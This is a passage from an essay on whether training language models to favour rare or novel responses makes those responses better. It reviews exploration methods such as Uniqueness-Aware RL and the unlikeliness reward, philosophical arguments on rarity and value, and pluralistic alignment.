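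If each cell held metaphors for time built on one image, MAP-Elites would keep the best metaphor for each image, such as a river, a glacier or a filing cabinet. It would keep the filing cabinet metaphor, though mediocre, because it compares it only with other filing cabinet metaphors. This is useful to an engineer who wants several alternatives, such as other ways for a robot to walk after it damages a leg. It doesn't help choose a metaphor for a user who wants only one.

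### Uniqueness-Aware RL

Hu and colleagues apply similar ideas to language models. In their method, Uniqueness-Aware RL, a model makes eight attempts at a problem and an automatic check marks each one. GRPO turns the marks into advantages, a larger language model sorts the attempts into clusters by strategy, and the method then computes

new advantage = GRPO advantage / (cluster size)^α

Suppose four of eight attempts at a quadratic equation are correct. GRPO then gives each correct attempt an advantage of 0.94 and each wrong one −0.94. Six attempts use the quadratic formula, one uses factoring and one completes the square. With α = 1, the new advantages are as follows.

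| Attempts | Cluster size | Advantage of each |
|---|---|---|
| 3 correct, quadratic formula | 6 | 0.16 |
| 1 correct, factoring | 1 | 0.94 |
| 3 wrong, quadratic formula | 6 | −0.16 |
| 1 wrong, completing the square | 1 | −0.94 |

The correct attempt that used factoring gets six times as much encouragement as each correct attempt that used the formula. But wrong attempts that used the formula escape most of their penalty, while the failed attempt to complete the square gets the full penalty. One arithmetic slip could therefore discourage a promising but unusual strategy. Novelty search, by contrast, rewards new kinds of failure because they might lead to something useful.

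If all eight attempts are correct, every GRPO advantage is zero and stays zero when divided by the cluster size. Uniqueness-Aware RL therefore favours a rare strategy only when some attempts fail. If all eight responses were good, and seven used a river metaphor while one used a glacier, it would not favour the glacier response.

Hu and colleagues trained three models with seven or eight billion parameters each. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's area under the pass@k curve, which is roughly the average pass@k over all k up to 256.

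| Test | Before this training | GRPO | Uniqueness-Aware RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, a mathematics competition | 30.2% | 27.3% | 33.5% |
| Mathematics from Humanity's Last Exam | 29.1% | 27.3% | 29.1% |
| Olympiad physics | 32.2% | 30.4% | 34.7% |
| Medical diagnosis | 68.2% | 68.6% | 69.0% |

On the first three tests, ordinary GRPO made the model worse at this number of attempts. Uniqueness-Aware RL recovered the loss each time and produced clear gains on AIME and in physics. On Humanity's Last Exam it only matched the original model, and in medicine it beat GRPO by 0.4 points. With Qwen3-8B and up to 64 attempts, it scored 36.5% in physics, against 36.1% for DAPO, a training method also designed to preserve variety. The tables give no margins of error, so differences this small could be due to chance.

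The researchers also checked whether the model had learned more strategies. For 20 hard AIME problems, they collected human solution methods, usually three to five per problem, and counted how many each model found in 32 attempts. The trained and original models tied on 16 problems, and the trained model found more on the other four. On one geometry problem it found all five human methods, while the original model found two. But the comparison doesn't include a model trained with ordinary GRPO, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from favouring rare strategies.

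### The unlikeliness reward

A wrong solution can end in the right answer, which a check of the final answer would miss. He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, avoided this problem by training a model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Ordinary GRPO improved the model's results with up to 16 attempts per theorem, but with several hundred attempts the model did worse than before training. GRPO had almost never raised the probability of the least likely correct proofs.

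These proofs matter because of how repeated attempts add up. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose training raises p by a fifth. On a problem where p is 1/2, pass@1 rises from 50% to 60%, but pass@512 was already practically 100%. On a problem where p is 1/512, pass@1 rises only from 0.20% to 0.23%, while pass@512 rises from 63% to 70%. Making rare solutions more likely therefore helps someone who can check hundreds of attempts far more than it helps someone who reads only one.

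He and colleagues had the model write 32 proofs of each theorem and ranked them by probability. Under their *unlikeliness reward*, a wrong proof scores 0, and a correct proof scores between 0.75 if it is the most probable and almost 1 if it is the least probable. Training can discourage a correct proof, although they write that correctness still determines whether each proof is encouraged or discouraged. For example, if 31 of the 32 proofs are correct, the average score is about 0.84, so a correct proof that scores 0.75 is below average and training makes it less likely. The method skips theorems for which all 32 proofs are correct, so it too ignores rarity when every response is good.

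The next table shows how many of 9,600 theorems each version proved during training, with 32 attempts at each.

| Training | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| None | 7,707 |
| GRPO | 7,860 |
| GRPO with two updates per batch | 8,008 |
| GRPO with the unlikeliness reward | 8,023 |
| GRPO with both changes | 8,065 |

The last three versions also used a larger KL penalty, which by itself kept the model from getting worse at high numbers of attempts but did little to improve it.

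The third row shows that most of the gain doesn't require a reward for rarity. Updating the model twice on each batch of proofs produced nearly the same gain, even though common and rare proofs earned the same score. GRPO limits how far one batch can raise a proof's probability. The first update can bring common proofs to that limit, so the second mainly raises the probability of rare ones. The main advantage of the unlikeliness reward is speed, since a second update lengthens each training step from about 190 seconds to 260.

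The unlikeliness reward slightly lowered success with one or two attempts. In a larger experiment, He and colleagues' model performed about as well as one that DeepSeek had trained from the same starting point with ordinary GRPO and different data. With 128 attempts, their model proved 88.8% of a set of held-out theorems, and DeepSeek's proved 87.5%. On miniF2F, a standard test, the figures were 50.6% and 51.2%.

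### Bonuses for untried answers

Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, give a bonus for rare final answers instead of rare methods. Their mathematics problems have one correct answer each, so the bonus can't favour one correct answer over another. It is meant to make the model try different answers until it finds the right one.

The first version adds a bonus proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the model has given that answer to that problem during training. Strictly speaking, this rewards novelty, and wrong answers earn the bonus too. The model solved more of the training problems, but its test results did not improve consistently. Song and colleagues suspect this was because the model revisited wrong answers. Such bonuses come from problems with noisy rewards, where trying an option again gives a better estimate of its value. An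 exact check shows the first time whether an answer is correct, so the model learns nothing new by repeating a wrong one.

The second version subtracts a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, an answer gains points until the model has given it four times and loses points after that. The third version penalises an answer for each copy of it in the current group of eight, regardless of how often the model gave it before. The table shows test results at the end of training on the harder of two problem sets.

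| Training reward | Llama 3.1 8B, pass@1 | Llama 3.1 8B, pass@32 | Qwen2.5-7B, pass@1 | Qwen2.5-7B, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 19.6% | 36.2% | 39.9% | 58.0% |
| Bonus for untried answers | 20.8% | 38.8% | 39.2% | 58.0% |
| The same bonus minus a constant | 24.2% | 39.3% | 41.9% | 58.9% |
| Penalty for copies in the group | 22.7% | 41.0% | 41.2% | 59.4% |

The bonus minus a constant worked best for a single attempt, and the penalty for copies worked best for 32 attempts. Song and colleagues also tried giving a bonus to answers that appeared only once in a group, but this brought no meaningful improvement.

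They also found that as training narrowed the range of the model's answers to problems it had solved, its answers to unsolved problems became less varied too. Over a long run, it solved fewer of the training problems than the base model did with the same number of attempts. If a loss of variety on easy problems carries over to hard ones, favouring a second correct method on an easy problem could help the model solve a hard one later.

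### The exploration argument

These experiments support an argument for rewarding rarity during training. Because a model learns only from what it produces, good responses that are rare at first may disappear before training reinforces them. Rewarding rarity makes the model more likely to find and keep them.

The argument gives a good reason to preserve rare solutions, but developers can do this without rewarding rarity. One way is the second update in He and colleagues' experiment. Another is to penalise wrong answers without rewarding correct ones. *CoRPO* (2025) describes evidence that this improved pass@k at every number of attempts, while rewarding only correct answers reduced variety. A third is to train equally on every correct solution found so far, as d'Aliberti and colleagues do. Averaged over five kinds of problem, their method beat eight others on both accuracy and variety. One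 of the eight was SetPO, which changes the training signal to favour varied solutions.

The argument is also much weaker once the search is over. After one robot has reached the goal, there is no reason to prefer another for stopping in an unusual corner. Song and colleagues note that in the classical theory, exploration usually ends with a policy that makes the same, best choice every time. A developer can therefore explore widely during training without releasing a varied model. The developer could use an exploratory model to find good solutions, then train a second model on the best of them.

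But some users keep searching after a model is trained. A mathematician with a proof checker can sample hundreds of proofs and keep any that work. Variety also helps when circumstances change. d'Aliberti and colleagues took eight answers from each model and then removed something the problem had allowed, such as a colour or an ingredient. Models trained with their method were more likely to have an answer that still worked. Someone who reads only one response benefits only if exploration has also improved single answers, as it did in Song and colleagues' better versions but not in He and colleagues' experiment.

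### Advice and essays without a reliable check

All of the successful language-model methods above used a program to check correctness. Essays have no such check, and a reward model or human rater will sometimes approve a bad one. These mistakes do more harm among rare responses if a smaller share of those are good. Suppose half of a model's common essays are good but only 5% of its unusual ones are, and a judge approves 90% of good essays and 10% of bad ones. Then 90% of the approved common essays are good, but only 32% of the approved unusual ones are, so a bonus for rare approved essays would mostly reward bad writing. The 5% is invented, but Saakyan and colleagues found that improbable expressions in two models' fiction were more often mistakes.

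Essays also resemble the maze without outer walls, because an essay can differ from earlier ones in endless ways that don't improve it. A model could keep collecting bonuses for these differences, like the agent in front of the noisy television. By contrast, the models that Song and colleagues studied gave fewer than 50 different answers to a mathematics problem on average, even after a great many attempts, so they could not keep finding new wrong answers forever.

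The results of advice may come too late for a developer to use them in scoring a response. Someone who asks whether to change jobs may need years to find out how the decision turned out, and will never learn how the alternative would have gone. Even a good result for one person would be weak evidence that the advice was sound.

The exploration argument still gives developers a reason to include some rare responses in the comparisons they show raters, and more of them where the reward model is least certain. If raters see only river metaphors, a reward model learns little about how good a glacier metaphor can be. Once raters have compared the two, training should follow their judgment. If they find the glacier metaphor better, its quality is reason enough to prefer it, but if they find the two equally good, exploration gives no further reason to favour it.

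## Whether being rare can make a response better

If people like a rare glacier metaphor and a common river metaphor equally, but the glacier metaphor is still better, then its rarity must itself be a merit. Philosophers have argued about similar questions for works of art, postage stamps and endangered animals, mostly by comparing judgements about particular cases.

### Novelty in the definition of creativity

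Creativity seems to be a merit that includes novelty. Psychologists mostly use what Runco and Jaeger (2012) called the standard definition, which requires a creative product to be both original and effective, meaning useful or suited to its purpose. The philosopher Margaret Boden adds that it must be surprising. The reason for requiring more than originality is that "there can be original nonsense", a point many writers credit to Immanuel Kant, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023).

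Kim and Runco, in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, turn the definition into a score. They use a weighted geometric mean, which with equal weights is

creativity = √(originality × effectiveness)

Like the products described earlier, this gives useless nonsense a score of zero, however original it is. Suppose the glacier and river metaphors both have an effectiveness of 0.8, but the glacier's originality is 0.9 and the river's is 0.1. The glacier then scores 0.85 and the river 0.28. The glacier is three times as creative only because the formula counts originality as part of creativity. Defining creativity this way doesn't show that a more creative metaphor is a better response.

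Creativity doesn't require rarity either. Boden counts an idea as creative if it is new to the person who has it, even if someone else had it first. Isaac Newton's invention of calculus was therefore creative whether or not Gottfried Leibniz invented it first. Its novelty to Newton means that he worked the method out instead of copying it, but doesn't make calculus any more useful to an engineer today.

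Philosophers also disagree about whether creative things have to be good. The stock counterexample is a creative method of torture. Berys Gaut replies that such a method can be good of its kind without being good. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird imagine an elaborate torture device that kills its victims before they suffer much. It isn't even good of its kind, but they think it may still be creative. If they are right, a creative response isn't necessarily good, let alone better because it is novel.

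### Value that depends on other things

A more direct argument is that some things are valuable partly because they are rare. G. E. Moore and many later philosophers thought that a thing's *final value*, the value it has for its own sake, could depend only on the thing itself. Rarity depends on what else exists, so on their view it could make a thing more useful or more expensive but couldn't add to its final value.

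Kagan's *Rethinking intrinsic value* (1998) argues against this restriction. One of its examples is the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation, which seems to matter for its own sake because of what Lincoln did with it, although an identical pen would not. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen's *A Distinction in Value* (2005) also concludes that final value can come from a thing's relations to other things, and rarity is a relation of this sort. Monroe Beardsley's example was a sheet of stamps with part of the picture upside down. Bradford's *Uniqueness, Intrinsic Value, and Reasons* suggests that Beardsley had in mind the Inverted Jenny, an American stamp of 1918 with an upside-down aeroplane. Only one sheet, containing 100 stamps, is known.

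These arguments show at most that rarity could add final value. Bradford gives examples in which it doesn't, such as a toothbrush twisted like a corkscrew by a fault at the factory. The toothbrush may be the only one of its kind, but that doesn't make it precious. Kagan and Beardsley allow for such cases by saying that uniqueness or rarity can increase a thing's value only if the thing already has some.

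Bradford objects even to this weaker claim. If something makes the world better, there is normally some reason to bring it about. About 650 Stradivarius instruments survive, and destroying all but one would make the last one unique. If uniqueness increased its value, we would have some reason to destroy the others, although the loss would far outweigh the gain. Bradford thinks we have no such reason. A defender could answer that the gain is too small to notice, but that makes it hard to explain why people would go to much greater lengths to protect the last Stradivarius than one of 650.

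The same objection applies to language models. If rarity made the glacier metaphor better, a developer could improve it without changing a word, by training other models to write more river metaphors. It is hard to believe that this would help the reader.

### Rare species, rare harms and rare errors

Endangered animals are probably the case where most people feel that rarity matters. In *Why Should We Care about Rare Species?*, Gunn (1980) argued that animal rights can't explain why exterminating a species is wrong, and that human interests protect only the species that enough people care about. Gunn concluded that the existence of each species has value in itself. This value doesn't depend on a species' numbers, so common species have it too. Kawall notes in *Environmental Diversity and the Value of the Unusual* that Gunn also rejected the idea that endangered species are valuable in the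 way that rare books are to collectors.

Other philosophers make value depend directly on numbers. J. Baird Callicott wrote that the preciousness of an individual deer is inversely proportional to the population of its species, which is the same formula as inverse cluster size. Taken literally, this has the odd implication that shooting half of a species of 1,000 deer would leave their total value unchanged, because the value of each surviving deer would double.

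James (2024), in *Rarity and Endangerment*, also objects that a tremendously harmful organism would not plausibly gain value by becoming rarer. Levi Tenen avoids this problem by treating rarity as an amplifier, which makes good things more valuable but may do nothing for neutral or bad ones. James doubts that rarity amplifies final value at all. When a zoo visitor learns that a rhino is one of the last Javan rhinos, its rarity may only draw her attention to value the rhino already had. James does accept that rarity can add value as a means, for example by pleasing visitors who know how few such rhinos are left.

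Kawall, by contrast, argues that people should value the unusual for itself. Holmes Rolston had denied that diversity has this kind of value, since a university would not let a foreign prince bring a slave to make it more diverse. Kawall replies that this shows only that justice matters more than diversity. Similarly, someone who rescues a child from a burning house and leaves a beautiful painting behind may still value beauty for itself.

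This is a good reply to Rolston, but it doesn't help when two options are equally bad. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and a model could answer Sydney, a common mistake, or Ballarat, a rare one. Both are equally wrong, so inaccuracy can't outweigh Ballarat's rarity. If rarity had value of its own, Ballarat would be the better answer, and it plainly isn't. One mistake might do less damage, perhaps because the user is more likely to notice it, but then it would be better because of its effects.

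### Reasons and what strengthens them

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy distinguishes several ways a consideration can bear on a decision. In *ethics without principles*, an interview with Marshall, he gives the example of detectives who find a gun in the butler's cupboard. Its location is a reason to think that the butler is guilty. The fact that nobody seems to have planted it there isn't a further reason, but it allows the location to count as one. If the gun did look planted, its location would point towards the butler's innocence. Dancy calls a consideration that counts for something a *favourer*, and one that allows another to count an *enabler*. He also recognises *intensifiers*, which make an existing reason stronger. For example, a stranger's need is a stronger reason to help if nobody else is around.

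Two pairs of poems help show which of these roles rarity could play. The poems in one pair are equally good, and those in the other are equally bad. In each pair, one poem is rare among a model's responses and the other is common.

| Role of rarity | Two good poems | Two bad poems |
|---|---|---|
| A reason in itself | The rare one is better | The rare one is better |
| A reason, but only if the poem is good enough | The rare one is better, by the same amount however good they are | No difference |
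| A strengthener of other reasons | The rare one is better, by more if both are excellent | No difference |
| Only a sign of other merits | No difference | No difference |

A quality threshold treats rarity as a reason that good quality enables, while multiplying quality by rarity treats it as a strengthener.

The bad poems count against treating rarity as a reason in itself. A limp poem about autumn leaves is no better if no other user ever gets one like it. Gaut partly disagrees, arguing that original nonsense has some merit over familiar nonsense because it reveals something about its author's intellect. But then the merit lies in the author's thinking, and originality is only evidence of it. That evidence is weak for a language model, since the improbable expressions that Saakyan and colleagues found in two models' fiction were more often mistakes.

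Two equally good poems are harder to judge, because people tend to imagine the rare one as fresher or more personal, and therefore better. It is easier to keep one poem fixed and change how many other people receive it. Suppose a model writes a poem for a retirement party. In one case, 1 in 1,000 users gets that poem, and in the other, 900 in 1,000 do. Nobody at the party has heard it before or ever learns how common it is, and the guests enjoy it equally in both cases.

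It is hard to say what would be better about the rare version. Someone who shares Beardsley's view of stamps may still feel that the rare version is a little more precious, and the case for rarity as a strengthener rests on that intuition. But James's suggestion that rarity draws attention to existing merits explains the intuition at least as well. Rarity is therefore at most a strengthener, and probably not even that when nobody knows the response is rare.

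Even if rarity were a reason to prefer one poem, it might not be a reason to prefer every rare response. Dancy's *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) defends the view that a reason in one case may be no reason, or even an opposite reason, in another. An unusual phrase might count in favour of a love poem and against instructions for assembling a cot.

### Do readers value novelty?

Whether readers care about novelty is an empirical question. *Creative Preference Optimization* (Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues, 2025) introduces a training method that scores novelty, surprise and diversity separately from quality. The researchers started with more than 200,000 responses people wrote in creativity tests, such as a request for new uses for a rope. Human raters had scored each response for creativity. The researchers turned some of the English responses into 42,058 preference pairs, in which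 the chosen response had the higher creativity score.

The method trains a model on these pairs with DPO, but it multiplies each pair's contribution to training by

(a × diversity) + (b × novelty) + (c × surprise) + (d × quality)

where a, b, c and d are adjustable weights and each score describes the chosen response. Diversity is the response's average distance from the other chosen responses to the same prompt, measured with embeddings. Surprise depends on how improbable another language model finds the response, and quality is a reward model's score. Novelty compares how far apart in meaning the response's words are with how far apart they usually are for that prompt. It ignores the direction of the difference, so a response whose words are unusually close in meaning also counts as novel.

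Song describes the method as explicitly rewarding novelty and surprise, but it does so only indirectly. A response that raters thought less creative remains the rejected one, however novel it is. A high novelty score only makes the model learn more from a choice that raters have already made. In Dancy's terms, novelty is an intensifier here, but the choice it strengthens already reflects originality because the raters were judging creativity.

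Ismayilzada and colleagues trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. In automatic tests, emphasising novelty, surprise or diversity in training produced the highest score on whichever measure was emphasised. This is expected, because the tests used the measures that guided the training. Adding the quality term raised quality and lowered the other scores. The main quality score isn't independent evidence that the responses were useful, because it came from a reward model trained on the same creativity preferences.

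The researchers also asked 15 people to make 320 comparisons between endings to an unfinished sentence, one written by a new model and the other by a baseline such as GPT-4o or a model trained with ordinary DPO. The version that emphasised novelty, diversity and surprise beat every baseline, and the version that also included quality did slightly worse. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash all completed "At a sleepover we ..." by describing a fort made of pillows or blankets, while the version without the quality term described a rollercoaster made of air mattresses.

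This is evidence that people found the new models' endings more creative, but only weak evidence of what readers value. The researchers asked participants to judge how "original, unique, and innovative" each idea felt. Someone could pick the rollercoaster on those grounds and still prefer to read about the fort. The researchers had also used a score that included novelty, diversity and surprise to choose each model's four best endings per prompt, so the comparison didn't use typical responses.

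The raters' scores for the original human responses show how far creativity can differ from merit. One test describes a student who plans to hand in a classmate's ideas as their own, and asks how the student could get away with it. Raters gave "I will not do the above" a low creativity rating and gave a high one to ruining the classmate's notebook with water.

A test on NoveltyBench comes closer to measuring usefulness, although a reward model judged the answers. The new models gave more distinct answers than a model trained only with supervised fine-tuning on highly rated responses, but they scored lower on usefulness. Since that score gives credit for each new answer, emphasising novelty seems to have made the individual answers worse.

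A better experiment would ask readers which response they would rather receive, without mentioning creativity, and tell only half of them how common each response is. If those readers chose rare responses more often than the others did, that would suggest that they value rarity itself, but it would not show that they are right to value it.

### Responses that a model can write again

Conclusions about violins and rhinos may not apply to responses, because a model can write the same response again, whereas nobody can make another Stradivarius. Bradford thinks the last Stradivarius would be so precious because nothing new could have some of the properties that make it valuable, such as who built it, so its loss would be permanent. Bradford calls this *irreplaceable value* and suggests that the reason to protect such an object grows roughly in inverse proportion to the number left. Callicott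 used the same formula for the value of each deer, but Bradford applies it only to the strength of the reason for protection, so it gives nobody a reason to destroy the other violins.

The glacier metaphor is good because of its image and wording, and a model can produce both again. Even if only one response in 1,000 uses a glacier, a few thousand more requests will almost certainly produce another. A model that its developer has deleted may be an exception, because it can't produce new text. That could justify keeping a record of its responses, but not preferring rare ones during training.

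James's account of rhinos applies better to AI responses. A fertile Javan rhino is valuable partly because it can help its species survive, which James calls *progenitive value*. A rare good response has similar value during training, but this is the exploration argument again, which concerns value as a means. Progenitive value also depends more on the risk of extinction than on rarity. James mentions the corpse plant, which is rare but not endangered. Likewise, a metaphor that a model reliably produces 1% of the time is not at risk of disappearing, and if a metaphor does disappear, a developer who has kept an earlier version of the model can recover it.

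Kawall's view depends less on whether anyone can make copies, because Kawall distinguishes being few in number from being unusual in kind. Thousands of recordings of John Cage's music exist, but it is still very unlike most other music. Similarly, a glacier metaphor could remain unusual compared with what people write even if a model gave it to everyone. Kawall's argument therefore doesn't support a bonus for responses that the model itself rarely gives. The benefits Kawall lists, such as fascination and having a story to share, depend on what the reader has come across before.

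Bradford also points out that producing more of a rare thing makes it less rare. Suppose a policy compares time to a river 90% of the time and to a glacier 10% of the time, and a response's rarity is the probability that another response differs from it. The river then has a rarity of 0.1 and the glacier 0.9, and the average over all responses is

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

If training makes the two equally common, the glacier's rarity falls to 0.5, but the average rises to 0.5. This average is the probability that two responses drawn at random differ, which is a measure of diversity. A developer who tried to maximise rarity across a whole policy would therefore in effect be maximising diversity. Diversity may have value of its own, and *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (Baum and Owe, 2024) examines that possibility in general terms. But that value would belong to the whole set of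 responses, and a user who asks for one poem sees only one of them.

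## Value pluralism and variety across users

Two responses can be hard to rank because they serve different values. Suppose a user asks whether to take a job abroad and leave an ageing father behind. One good reply stresses the user's freedom to build a life, and another stresses loyalty to the father. Freedom and loyalty may have no common measure that shows which reply is better.

*Value pluralism* is the view that there are several basic values that do not reduce to one. Isaiah Berlin, its best-known defender, argued that values such as liberty and equality can conflict and that no single scale settles every such conflict. If he was right, some prompts have several good responses and no best one. Not every response would be acceptable, though. A reply that misled the user about the father's health would serve neither freedom nor loyalty.

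### Neither better, worse nor equal

If two things are exactly equal in value, any improvement to one makes it better than the other. The blog post *Parity of Value* (2007) outlines an argument by the philosopher Ruth Chang that relies on this. Mozart seems neither more nor less creative than Michelangelo. A slightly more creative Mozart still wouldn't be more creative than Michelangelo, so the real Mozart and Michelangelo were not exactly equal either.

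The same seems true of the two replies about the job. Fixing a clumsy sentence in the freedom reply improves it but doesn't make it better than the loyalty reply. Chang (2002) describes four views of such cases in *The Possibility of Parity*.

| View | How the two replies compare |
|---|---|
| Epistemicism | One is better or they are equal, but it may be impossible to find out which |
| Incomparability | Neither is better, they are not equal, and no other comparison holds |
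| Indeterminacy | "Better" and "equally good" are too vague for any of these claims to be true or false |
| Parity | They are comparable, but by a fourth relation, being "on a par" |

Chang lists Joseph Raz among the defenders of incomparability, which Raz called incommensurability. Chang defends parity, partly with an argument about a chain of composers. Michelangelo is plainly more creative than Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad composer, so they are comparable. If Talentlessi improves in tiny steps until he is as creative as Mozart, and no tiny step can make a comparable pair incomparable, then Michelangelo and Mozart must be comparable too.

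Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument looks like the ancient puzzle of the heap. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, yet removing enough grains does. If "comparable" is vague in the same way, the chain proves nothing, but Chang denies that it is vague.

Chang thinks a choice between two options can be justified only if they are comparable. On that view, a developer can't justify choosing between incomparable responses but might be able to justify choosing between responses that are on a par, although Chang's article doesn't explain how. Neither parity nor incomparability gives extra weight to the rarer response.

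A reward model can't represent parity or incomparability, because it gives every response a number, so any two responses are either equal or ranked. Treating close scores as ties comes closer, since the loyalty reply can then tie with both versions of the freedom reply. But breaking these ties by rarity can create a cycle of preferences. Suppose the clumsy freedom reply is the rarest of the three and the corrected one is the most common. The developer would then prefer the clumsy reply to the loyalty reply for its rarity, the loyalty reply to the corrected one for its rarity, and the corrected reply to the clumsy one for its quality. The developer can avoid this cycle by first discarding any response that is worse than another, which removes the clumsy reply, and then comparing the rest on rarity.

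### Choosing when no response is best

If neither reply is best, a developer who trains a model always to give the loyalty reply needs a justification too. Consistency is one, because two sisters who ask the same question get the same advice, and a predictable model is easier to test. But consistency would equally justify always giving the freedom reply. In practice, developers often make this choice without noticing, when training turns the preference of a small majority of raters into the reply the model almost always gives, as described earlier.

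Choosing at random between two aligned replies, with even odds, treats them alike and doesn't require anyone to measure rarity. Ordinary sampling doesn't give even odds if the model produces one reply 90% of the time. A bonus for the rarer reply would bring the odds closer to even, but value pluralism gives no reason to make that reply the more likely one. Random choice is also better suited to picking a metaphor than to giving someone advice about an ageing father.

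For such advice, it is usually better to ask the user what matters most to them, since they will have to live with the decision. In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) recommend asking a question when missing information would change the responsible answer. When people with a legitimate stake disagree about values, the paper recommends presenting several positions, adapting to the user's context or letting those affected take part in the decision.

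Bao and colleagues tested four models on 91 invented prompts that involved conflicting goals, disagreement or missing information. Only 13.7% of the 364 responses handled the problem well. The prompts were written to expose such failures, so the figure doesn't estimate how often they occur in ordinary use. Bao and colleagues also argue that common tests discourage good responses to such prompts, because a clarifying question can score lower than a fluent guess. Developers often drop examples on which raters disagree, which removes evidence that more than one answer is defensible.

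Rarity can't replace the user's answer, because it doesn't show what this user cares about. The loyalty reply may be rare because few people would want it, or because the raters came from a culture that values independence.

### Three forms of pluralism

A model can serve people with different values without giving them unusual responses. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways for a model to be pluralistic.

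An *Overton pluralistic* model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", a political science term for the ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. To find these answers, they suggest surveying people, grouping similar replies and setting a minimum level of support. A view above the minimum belongs in the response whether 10% or 55% of people hold it, so being rare gives it no advantage. The approach needs long responses, and a badly drawn window can create false balance.

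A *steerable* model faithfully reflects a value or perspective when someone asks for it. If the user with the ageing father asks for advice from a Confucian point of view, the model should be able to give it, even if it rarely does so unprompted. Steerability therefore doesn't require a model to express rare views often, as long as it can express them on request. Developers still have to decide which views to allow, and a model may stereotype a group. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalisation as a form of steerability, since it adapts the model to one user's values.

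A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. Researchers can use such a model to try out a survey before paying for human participants. For a general chatbot, it is unclear which population to match, and many open-ended questions have no survey data. A model that matches a population will also repeat harmful opinions that are common in it, unless the developer excludes them.

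*Distributional* pluralism considers how many people hold a value, which goes beyond Berlin's view of how values relate to each other. On Berlin's view, loyalty to parents could be a basic value even if only a small minority recognised it. The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore separates the form of pluralism from whose judgements count, whether those of a whole population, a country or a smaller group.

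### Proportional answers and a rarity bonus

An example from Slocum and colleagues shows how matching a population differs from rewarding rarity. In their imagined survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, 55% of respondents choose a higher minimum wage, 20% choose better access to education and job training, 15% choose a universal basic income, and 10% choose lower taxes on the wealthy to create jobs.

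A distributionally pluralistic model would give the four answers in these proportions. Soft Preference Learning can achieve this with λ = 1, if the answers start out equally likely and e^score is proportional to each answer's share of the votes. Suppose a developer then adds a rarity bonus of w × −ln(survey share) to each score. The result is

probability of an answer ∝ (survey share)^(1 − w)

The table shows what happens as the weight w increases.

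| Weight on rarity | Minimum wage | Education | Basic income | Lower taxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (proportional) | 55% | 20% | 15% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 24% | 20% | 17% |
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 1.5 | 14% | 24% | 28% | 34% |
| 2 | 8% | 21% | 28% | 43% |

Any bonus for rarity makes the lower-taxes answer appear more often than its 10% share of support warrants, and a weight above 1 makes the least popular answer the most common. Even if the bonus shrank as an answer became more common and led to equal shares, the lower-taxes answer would still appear two and a half times as often as its support warrants.

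Equal shares also depend on how somebody divides the answers. If the survey had listed education and job training separately, each of the five answers would get 20%, so the two together would get 40% instead of 25%. Splitting the answer makes no difference under proportional representation, because the two parts still add up to the original 20%.

Standard training would put almost all the probability on the minimum wage. A rarity bonus could bring the model closer to the survey results, but the developer needs those results to know when to stop.

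Even the proportional model serves individual users poorly on this question. One user in ten would read that lower taxes are the best solution, more than half would read that a higher minimum wage is, and none would learn that people disagree. An Overton pluralistic response could describe all four proposals to everyone, along with the evidence for each. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to train a single small model to write such responses, whereas an earlier system combined the output of several models.

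### When many users get the same answer

Variety may matter to a population even when it makes no difference to any one user. Suppose 1,000 people ask for a metaphor to use in a speech about time, and 900 of them get a river. Each has a good metaphor, and if every speech has a different audience, nobody loses anything. But a teacher who reads thirty essays with the same river metaphor will notice the repetition, and so might a town council whose residents all propose the same plan for the high street. Sorensen and colleagues cite research suggesting that exposure to diverse ideas improves deliberation.

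A developer can prevent this better than any user can, because the developer's choices affect every conversation. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (January 2026), which describes the character and behaviour the company wants its models to have, takes a similar view. It suggests imagining 1,000 different people sending the same message, and treats a response as more like a policy than an individual choice. It also warns that a model talking to so many people could have an outsized effect on society. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to favour approaches that help people reason well, and to avoid encouraging excessive dependence on AI or "a homogenization of views".

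That is a reason to care about variety across users, but the constitution doesn't recommend giving some users rarer answers. It says the AI should give balanced information on political questions, offer several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. This is closer to Overton pluralism. Two users could read the same balanced response and form different opinions.

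The classic experiments on whether AI makes people's work more alike used models that are now several generations old. Slocum and colleagues cite two, both published in 2024. Doshi and Hauser let some writers of very short stories take ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated these stories as more creative on average than those by unaided writers, but the stories were more similar to one another. Padmakumar and He had people write argumentative essays alone, with a base model, or with a model trained on human feedback. Only the model trained on feedback made the essays significantly more alike. The text it contributed was less varied, but the parts people wrote themselves were not noticeably affected, which suggests that the writers' own ideas did not converge.

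A more recent study, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), measured how well models' answers cover what people want. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four responses to each. Many of the responses differed either on how secular or traditional their values were, or on whether they favored personal autonomy or economic and physical security. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 models.

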